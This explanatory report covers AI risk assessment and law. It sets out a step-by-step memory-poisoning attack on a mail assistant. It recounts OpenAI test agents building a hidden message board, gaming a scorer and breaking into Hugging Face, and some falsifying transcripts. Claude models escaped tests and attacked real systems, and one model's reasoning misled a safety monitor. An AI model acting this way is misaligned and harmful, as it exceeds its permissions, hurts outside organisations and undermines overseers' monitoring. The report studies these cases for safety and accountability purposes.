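Accounts of the GPT-4o update disagree on whether sycophancy was identified before launch, which internal records could resolve. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a Slack channel devoted to it, apparently before the launch. If messages from before 24 April named sycophancy and reached whoever approved the update, OpenAI overruled a specific warning. If the messages only described an odd tone, or stayed within the team, the larger fault was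 the lack of a test for sycophancy.

Georgetown Law's list of open questions covers much of this evidence, including internal research and messages about sycophancy, the results the update needed for approval, and who authorised it. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

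The mail assistant's maker could make such questions easier to answer by saving a dated copy of its risk list, test results and testers' objections at every release, and the reason for overriding each objection. But staff may write less down if they expect a court to read those records, and testers' doubts are easy to overrule if nobody has recorded them.

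## When the product's own actions are the danger

GPT-4o and Bing Chat did harm through the text they wrote. An agent can also send a message, delete a file or run a program, so it can do damage even if nobody believes what it writes and no attacker is involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers while trying to pass the test.

### Tools, memory, permissions and other agents

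When an assistant can use tools, its mistakes can take effect at once, as when it sends a reply to the wrong Maria. Tools also let an agent work through many steps, and errors build up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time.

Memory lets something an agent read last month affect what it does today. Permissions limit the damage from a bad action, but an agent may have many more than its task requires. Other agents can send it requests that no person has read.

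Because all of these interact, Microsoft argues in its transparency report that one-off assessments and tests of individual models work less well for agents. The company has developed new threat modelling techniques for them, and its workshops on the subject have drawn more than 3,000 engineers. It names four risks that the techniques should find, but doesn't define them. In the mail assistant, they might look like this:

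| Risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | An agent uses one of its tools in a way that does harm | The user wants a tidy inbox, so the assistant deletes 4,000 unread messages |
| Permission escalation | An agent gains access that its task does not call for | The assistant can't open a folder, finds an administrator's password in an old message and uses it |
| Memory poisoning | Someone plants false or hostile content in what an agent remembers | A stranger's message makes the assistant remember a false address for the accounts department |
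| Cross-agent interference | One agent disrupts or misleads another | The assistant and a colleague's scheduling agent keep moving the same meeting and send 60 notices in an hour |

STRIDE covers permission escalation under elevation of privilege and memory poisoning under tampering, but it has no obvious category for an assistant that empties an inbox because the user asked it to tidy up.

Lists like this go out of date quickly. Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to its list of agent failure modes a year after the first version, partly because open-source software for building agents had spread faster than security specialists were ready for. People used one such program, OpenClaw, to build more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours of its release.

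### How Microsoft mapped the risks of memory

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains how memory changed the threat model for Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker who previously had to succeed within a single prompt can now plant something in memory and benefit later, when the user is less likely to be suspicious. Memory also holds private information and influences which tools the agent uses, and these two roles need different protection.

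Suppose the mail assistant's maker adds memory so that the assistant can learn users' preferences. A poisoned memory could then leak a contract in four steps:

1. On Monday, a stranger's message includes hidden text with a false address for the accounts department and an instruction to remember it.
2. The user asks for a summary of the message. The assistant writes one and also saves the address.
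3. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to send a contract to accounts, and the assistant takes the address from its memory.
4. The user approves the message, because sending it was the user's own idea and the address looks plausible.

A filter on incoming mail can stop this attack only on Monday, when the stranger's message arrives. By the time the contract is sent, the user may have deleted that message, and nothing in the new request comes directly from outside. If the assistant loads the memory into every prompt, the false address will appear in 600 requests over 30 days.

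Microsoft's account follows a memory from creation to investigation:

| Stage | What could go wrong | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Hidden instructions create a memory | Filters remove hostile content, and another check compares the tool's action with what the user wanted |
| Storage | Private memories reach the wrong people | The rules for mailbox data, including encryption and separation between customers, also apply to memories |
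| Retrieval | An old or altered memory leads to a bad action | The system should check each memory's relevance, age and integrity before using it |
| Investigation | Nobody can tell how a memory got there | An audit log records each update |

Microsoft lists the retrieval check among the design principles that guide its future work, but describes the other responses as available now. It also calls full tracing, from the original document to the later action, a goal. Until that works, an investigator might see that the assistant's memory changed on Monday but not which message changed it. Microsoft gives no figures for how many poisoned memories its filters catch.

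Part of this map came from attacks on the product. The case study draws on flaws that Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror reported to Microsoft's security team. Copilot's memory also went through a Sensitive Uses review, according to Microsoft's *Principles and approach*. Microsoft's Foundry platform, where developers can build their own agents, has offered a memory service since November 2025. Microsoft recommends that these developers simulate attacks on memory before release.

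### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

When someone poisons an agent's memory, a threat modeller can list that person as the adversary. But an agent can also cause an intrusion while pursuing its assigned task, even when the user is honest and nobody has injected any instructions. The threat modeller then has no clear adversary to list.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI left out the safeguards that protect its products to measure the models' full ability. It intended the test environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

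Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

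Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success. However, they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

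According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

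The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they all installed software through the same internal service. That service gave them a way to reach one another and, because it had security flaws, the internet. A data flow diagram of the test would probably have shown the service as a trusted supplier of software.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs left notes for one another in the same service, and an internal team saw some of this activity, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, but they advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its security tests on 7 July, and the agents started a new message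 board the next day.

Some staff therefore knew about the message board before the attack, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know it existed or understand how much it mattered.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine most of these warnings. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

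### Four incidents with Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

All four happened in security exercises that the same outside partner had built. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As in OpenAI's case, isolation failed. The details that Anthropic published in September suggest that each incident also undermined a second assumption, about how the model would behave:

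| Model | What it did | Second assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | It would stop if the evidence showed that its surroundings were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records | It would check whether it had permission |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | It could tell the internet from a copy |
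| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | It could give up |

Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what Claude believed.

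Anthropic revised that explanation in September. Its researchers edited the evidence in the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, then reran Mythos 5 from various points. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that Claude was reckless in pursuing its task. The company also regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

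Anthropic believes that proper isolation of the exercises would have prevented all four incidents. That is probably true, but poor isolation can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that its models could behave this badly. The company had never tested them on a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

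An earlier decision about training probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't succeed. The version without those tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave users' approval more weight than a vague sign of trouble.

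### Three ways to model an agent

A team can treat an agent that causes harm without an attacker as a faulty component, an insider or a controlled process.

Engineers estimate how often a component will fail, then reduce that rate or add a backup. This works when the mail assistant confuses two Marias, because the team can measure how often that happens. It works less well for an agent that keeps trying. When Anthropic simulated a filter on Mythos 5's actions, the model often tried something similar after being blocked. Such an agent needs to get through only once, like an attacker who sends hundreds of hostile messages. Backups also help less when the components can cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did.

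An insider is someone with legitimate access who might misuse it, such as an accountant who could pay a false invoice. Security teams already limit what one employee can do alone and keep logs the employee can't change. They also don't take a suspect's word for what happened. Anthropic learned the value of this when it tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated, so it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

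But calling an agent an "insider" suggests disloyalty, and a team that looks for disloyalty may miss an agent that goes too far to complete its assigned task. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. Teams also can't rely on fear of dismissal or prosecution, which deters some employees, in place of technical limits on an agent.

The third approach comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on the principle that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because nobody keeps the whole system within safe limits. Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). For the mail assistant, the team would:

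1. list the losses to prevent, such as a confidential file reaching an outsider, and the conditions that could lead to them;
2. draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives;
3. look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in particular circumstances;
4. work out why a controller might give such a command, or fail to give a necessary one.

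A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Here they are for two of the controllers, the assistant and the employer's administrator:

| Way of being unsafe | The assistant sends a reply | The administrator switches off sending |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when it should | A cancellation never goes out, and the firm has to pay | The assistant is leaking files, but sending stays on |
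| The controller acts when it shouldn't | A contract goes to a competitor | Staff can't send an urgent safety warning |
| The timing or order is wrong | The reply goes out before the user has checked the attachment | Sending stops an hour after the first leak |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | Only half the customers receive a product recall | Sending resumes before anyone has fixed the fault |

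The team then asks why the assistant might send a contract to a competitor. The cause could be a stranger's hidden instructions, a poisoned memory, two contacts with the same name, or an assistant that treats an empty inbox as its goal. STPA starts from the dangerous action, so the team can record the risk without first naming an adversary.

The method also covers decisions by the people in charge. When OpenAI's staff advised on 27 June that the run didn't have to stop, they omitted a control action that the situation required. The suspension of testing, a safety measure, ended too soon when testing resumed on 7 July. Poor feedback was the likely cause in both cases, since news of the message board had not reached the right leaders. An attack tree that started from the agents' goal would probably have left out both decisions.

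Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent internally and wants to show that the agent won't leak sensitive information. Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions and explored how some could arise. He concluded that STPA can reveal causes that less structured methods may miss, and suggested using it alongside tests of what models can do. Because the system was hypothetical, the paper shows that the method can be applied to such a case, but not how many real incidents it would predict.

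With STPA, as with a data flow diagram, the team can analyse only what it draws. OpenAI's agents communicated through a service that nobody had meant as a link between them. The table of control actions is also much easier to fill in for a mail assistant with a few tools than for an agent that can write and run any program. For such an agent, the team would have to group actions under broad headings, such as "connects to a system outside the company".

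A sensible team would use all three approaches. Failure rates suit accidents the team can count, and the insider model helps the team decide what an agent may access and whose records to trust. But only STPA leads the team to look at the people who run the agent and might fail to stop it.

### Reviewing tests as well as releases

A review timed for release would have come too late for these incidents. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a release review might never have covered it. The first signs of trouble had appeared earlier, during training. One of the Claude incidents also involved an internal research model, and another involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

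Tests of dangerous abilities are especially risky because developers switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. The test environment may then be the only thing keeping the agent out of other people's computers. Microsoft acknowledges that agents need guardrails, monitoring and a plan for responding to problems both during pre-release testing and after release.

An ordinary test can also do harm. Suppose the mail assistant's maker runs its 10,000 requests involving two people with the same name, but uses copies of real mailboxes and forgets to disconnect the mail server. All 10,000 replies would go to real people, and some would go to the wrong person, perhaps with a real salary letter attached.

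The maker should therefore write a short impact assessment and threat model for the test itself, which would settle:

- what the agent could reach if isolation failed, and who owns those systems;
- whether every task has a solution, and what the agent can do if it finds none;
- who watches the test, and who can stop it without asking permission;
- how soon the company would tell outsiders about an intrusion.

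Safety teams can't review every run in advance when there are as many as the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched, and delaying tests could leave dangerous abilities undiscovered. But many runs share an environment, so a team can review the environment once and again whenever it changes. One partner had built the exercises in all four Claude incidents, so checking that partner's work might have revealed the open connection. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

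OpenAI emphasises that its products have safeguards that the test lacked, and that the incident did not affect its customers' data. These points are relevant to ChatGPT users, but not to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI also accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the signs.

Critics disagree about what went wrong. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that OpenAI's case is mainly about containment and that established security practices still decide the outcome. He is right that better containment would probably have prevented both companies' incidents, but it would not have helped in the British test, where the model had internet access by design.

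Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that none of the models would have hacked anyone without prompting. The developers had set them hacking exercises, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would break into something, but nobody had asked the models to attack real outsiders. Anthropic also saw related behaviour in simulated programming tasks that had nothing to do with security. Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic built those tasks to provoke such behaviour, so ordinary use should produce much lower rates.

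Others question how independent the investigations were. OpenAI set the scope of METR's work and could remove non-public information from its report, although METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called these terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law requiring it if companies won't agree.

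The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR's agreement with Anthropic on the Claude incidents goes further than its agreement with OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, employees may share confidential information with it, and both sides can agree to extend the initial eight weeks.

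## Which risks the law expects a developer to foresee

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Whether he is right depends on what OpenAI knew and on what "foreseeable" means in law. Laws also differ in what they require a company to do about a risk it should have foreseen.

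### Duties to assess and duties to prevent

A duty to assess requires a company to look for risks, usually before release, and record what it finds. A company that never looks breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt. Whether a company has met a duty to prevent harm depends on how its product behaves and whether its safeguards were good enough.

If the mail assistant's maker records the risk that it will confuse two people named Maria, estimates 730 disclosures a year and adds an approval screen, the maker has probably met a duty to assess risks. But if a salary letter still goes to the wrong Maria, the colleague whose salary it reveals could argue that the maker breached a duty to prevent the leak.

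A risk is legally foreseeable if a reasonably careful company would have expected it, given what people knew at the time. A risk can meet this test even if the developer's own reviewers missed it.

In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact chain of events. The developer of a mail assistant could foresee a leak caused by hidden instructions, even if nobody predicted that the instructions would arrive in a calendar invitation.

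The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless. Manufacturers normally have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this would not help one that missed the defect because it hadn't read the research.

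### Data protection impact assessments

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-established duty to assess. It falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. If a planned use is likely to put people's rights at high risk, particularly because it involves new technology, Article 35 requires the controller to write a data protection impact assessment before starting. The assessment must contain:

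- a systematic description of what the controller will do with the data, and why;
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures planned to deal with those risks.

Article 36 also requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing the data if the assessment indicates that the risk would be high unless the controller acted to reduce it. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has applied this to the residual risk, though the wording could also mean the risk before any mitigation.

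The mail assistant would almost certainly need an assessment, since it applies new technology to the mail of 10 million people and everyone who writes to them. The controller would probably be the employer, which decides why its staff use the assistant, but the maker knows far more about how it works. The employer can't write a good assessment unless the maker tells it what data the assistant stores, how long it keeps that data and who receives it.

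The law allows controllers some room for error in an impact assessment. In a 2019 case about police use of facial recognition, the High Court of England and Wales held that a controller must exercise reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry. An assessment fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking.

### Snap's five assessments of My AI

The ICO applied these rules to Snap's chatbot, My AI, and *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives an unusually full account of the company's assessments. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers on 27 February and for all UK users on 19 April. Before the wider release, more than a third of the chatbot's daily users were aged 13 to 17.

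Snap's first assessment is dated 24 February, three days before launch. Snap revised it on 13 April, 19 May and 26 May. In all four versions, Snap rated harm to teenagers as probable and significant, rated the residual risk as high, and accepted that risk.

On the face of it, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch, but it did not. In March it asked for a meeting with My AI on the draft agenda, and they met on 20 April, the day after the full release. Snap then declined an informal request to share its assessment, which it called a "live document". It handed over the four versions of the assessment after the ICO issued a formal demand.

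In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. If it had made the notice final, Snap might have had to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had completed an adequate assessment. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, described the provisional findings as suggesting "a worrying failure", according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). The ICO provisionally found fault with every required part of the assessment, and Snap sent a fifth version less than seven weeks later:

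| Required part | Provisional fault in the first four versions | What the fifth version added |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Did not explain clearly how Snap used data for advertising or how long it kept the data | A step-by-step account of what Snap shared with OpenAI and Microsoft, with retention periods and user numbers |
| Necessity and proportionality | Did not consider how generative AI might change what people share | A comparison with search engines and similar services |
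| Risks | Did not assess advertising to teenagers, sensitive data on a large scale or users' poor understanding of the technology | Seven general risks, with reasons for each rating, and a separate analysis for teenagers |
| Measures | Lacked extra protection for teenagers at launch, and relied on policies without explaining them | Protections for teenagers, the expected effect of each measure, and alternatives that Snap had rejected |

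Snap said the "high" rating for teenagers was a mistake. A senior executive stated in writing that the residual risk had been judged medium in meetings just before launch. Someone had recorded this wrongly in the first version, and nobody noticed when the error was carried into the next three. The ICO accepted the explanation, though it pointed out that Snap had also called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous".

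In May 2024 the ICO concluded that Snap had not broken the duty to consult and that its assessment complied with Article 35 as of 22 November 2023, the date of the fifth version. It therefore had no grounds for an enforcement notice. The ICO made no final finding on whether the earlier versions complied, and it did not examine whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law.

The lawyer Boardman notes in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that penalties for past conduct, such as fines and reprimands, are a separate question. The decision contains neither. Stephen Almond, the official who signed the decision, called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" in the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024).

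Snap changed its impact assessment much more than it changed My AI. In December 2023 it introduced a new notice for people using My AI for the first time. According to Boardman, the notice restored a warning against sharing sensitive information, which Snap had removed during the rollout. Snap later let parents switch My AI off for their teenagers. The ICO credited Snap with putting protections for teenagers in place, but at least one of those it listed was not new, because by July 2023 Snap was already telling OpenAI's model when a user was under 18.

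The ICO did not test whether My AI's answers had become safer, and it declined to judge some of Snap's reasoning. For example, Snap had considered whether people would tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and decided that they would probably be "more tentative". The ICO accepted this as evidence that Snap had thought about the question, without deciding whether the answer was reasonable.

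The duty to consult also depends on a rating that the company gives itself. Boardman suggests automatically checking any assessment that records a high residual risk, which would have caught Snap's error. But staff would soon learn that only a "high" rating brings in a regulator. If the mail assistant leaks 730 private documents a year, its owner has a strong incentive to rate that risk "medium".

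### Grok and new features on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar duty to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess risks such as the spread of illegal content, both every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks they identify. The UK's Online Safety Act likewise requires providers to carry out a new risk assessment before they make a significant change to a service.

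These duties became important when users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, edit photographs to undress real women and, in some cases, children. In January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. The investigation covered whether X had written a specific assessment and sent it to the Commission before deployment. The UK media regulator, Ofcom, was already investigating X, including whether it had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes.

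In February, Ireland's data protection regulator opened a GDPR inquiry that covered the duty to write an impact assessment, and the ICO opened an investigation into Grok's use of personal data. Neither announcement established that X had broken the law. X replied to the criticism in January by saying that it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, and that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. California is also investigating xAI, which developed Grok, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

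X could be found to have broken the duty to assess risk even if its new restrictions work perfectly, because the law required a written assessment before launch. A platform could also write a thorough assessment but break the separate duty to reduce the risk by choosing weak safeguards.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, bans companies from putting AI systems on the market that are intended to produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also bans systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

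A grace period for the ban ended on 2 December 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. To comply, a company must do more than document the risk. It must have safeguards that prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, even when users try to bypass those safeguards in foreseeable ways. The explanatory text gives no failure rate at which an outcome becomes "reproducible", so regulators will have to decide whether one image in a million attempts is too many.

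### The AI Act's other duties

The same amendment delayed most of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates. The main duties now apply as follows:

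| Duty | Who has it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most advanced general-purpose models | The model's developer | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Find the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of stand-alone high-risk systems | The system's provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Do the same for high-risk AI in products such as machinery and toys | The system's provider | 2 August 2028 |
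| Assess the effect of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them | Public bodies and some private firms, such as lenders | 2 December 2027 |

High-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An ordinary mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but one intended for ranking job applicants would. A mail assistant's maker can avoid the high-risk rules by excluding recruitment from the intended uses, but an employer that then adapts the assistant for recruitment may take on the provider's duties.

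The provider of a high-risk system will also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The AI Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This is broader than the definition in ISO/IEC 42005, so a provider that relied on the standard could leave out a stranger who sends hidden instructions, even though the Act may require it to consider that risk.

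### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The AI Act's duties may not apply to the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which in the Act means planned trials outside a laboratory. A closed test from which an agent escapes doesn't obviously fit either description.

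Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to call an escaped agent a product put into service.

The Commission has given at least three reasons why the law could apply:

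- An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.
- The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market.
- It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

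The virus argument could justify a penalty after an escape, but it is a weak basis for a duty to assess. An assessment is most useful before the test starts, when the company doesn't know whether the model will escape. The argument based on a model's whole life cycle avoids this problem for models that a company later sells. It works less well for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release it.

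The argument about internal use could cover that model, but regulators plan to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to cover such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks the existing text can't be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" once an agent starts operating in the real world.

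The exemption is sensibly meant to keep the law from obstructing research. Companies run huge numbers of tests, and most can't hurt anyone outside the company. But a test's danger depends on what the agent can reach, not on whether the company plans to sell the agent. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for properly isolated tests and require a short assessment when a test switches off safeguards or might let an agent reach the internet.

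People who follow the law closely also disagree about its penalties. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees advanced models, cannot restrict a model's sale in the EU. Soares reports that since August the office has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

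By September, the Commission had sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to file a report required under the Act about an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with the software service RubyGems.

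The European Commission could open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, though its decision may slip to January. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to a Bloomberg report and says neither company has commented publicly.

### California's case against OpenAI

California accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These claims don't rely on a duty to write an assessment. The state argues that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

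The claim that the attack was foreseeable rests partly on OpenAI's own statements and records. The company had warned for almost ten years about cyberattacks using AI. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments and ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's staff had seen agents use the forbidden message board in June. This evidence is harder to dismiss as hindsight than a warning that surfaces only after a failure.

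It is harder to argue that anyone should have expected agents to attack Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. California may not need to show that if the court asks only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as in negligence cases. It would be enough to show that OpenAI should have foreseen that agents trained to find security flaws might use them to leave a poorly isolated test. The state would still have to prove that OpenAI's conduct violated the laws it has chosen to invoke.

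OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified.

Similar trouble at other companies could help or hurt OpenAI. It may mean that OpenAI was not unusually careless, but a risk that the whole industry knew about is easier to foresee. Anthropic and Google disclosed their own break-ins only after the Hugging Face attack, so those disclosures can't show what OpenAI should have known beforehand.

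California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and an order to stop the practices. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, the penalty would be about $1.75 million. An order that changes how OpenAI runs its tests would matter much more to the company than the penalty, unless the court counts violations very differently.

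### Better reviews or more paperwork

Supporters of legal duties can cite Snap, whose first four assessments gave one-word ratings without reasons. A formal notice led to a far better assessment within weeks. Because the law required Snap to write an assessment, the ICO could also demand it when Snap preferred not to share it. Without that duty, people outside the company might never have learned that four versions in a row recorded a high risk to teenagers.

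Critics can point to the same case, because the ICO judged whether Snap had described and reasoned about the risks, and mostly left open whether its conclusions were right. One of Boardman's lessons for other companies is "Longer is better", and she describes the extra detail as "padding out the analysis". She also suggests that language models could help companies spell out their reasoning more cheaply. That would make a fluent explanation weaker evidence that anyone at the company had thought about the risk. The data science team in the study by Nahar and colleagues, which filled in its forms afterwards to satisfy clients, could have used a language model to produce much longer forms with no more thought.

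Snap's case supports the narrower conclusion that a regulator who reads an assessment closely can get the developer to improve it and make a few changes to the product. It can't show what happens to the many assessments that no regulator reads. It also doesn't show that teenagers came to less harm, since the ICO didn't measure that.

A duty to prevent harm is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than a duty to assess it, but lawmakers can write one only for harms they can describe in advance. The ban on intimate images can take this form because a regulator can test a product by trying to produce the forbidden image. A rule against "harmful summaries" would be much harder to apply to the mail assistant, so duties to assess are still useful for products with many possible uses.

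The delay to the high-risk rules gives researchers a chance to measure the effect of a legal duty. They could record how makers of recruitment software test and change their products now, then look again after December 2027. Other changes in the technology would complicate the comparison, but researchers could use similar software sold only outside the EU as a control. Regulators could also ask companies to list in every assessment what they changed, delayed or dropped because of it. For the mail assistant, the list might include the screen that shows the full address and the decision to launch in English before Portuguese.

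## Limiting harm from failures nobody foresaw

Some failures get past even a good review. A developer can prepare for them by limiting what the product can do, releasing it to a few people first and being ready to withdraw it.

### Safeguards that work without a named threat

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that some safeguards can prevent a dangerous action without anyone detecting a specific danger first. If the mail assistant can't delete mail permanently, for example, then a stranger's message, a false memory or an odd interpretation of "tidy" can't lead it to do so. A filter for hidden instructions, by contrast, helps only if somebody has thought of hidden instructions.

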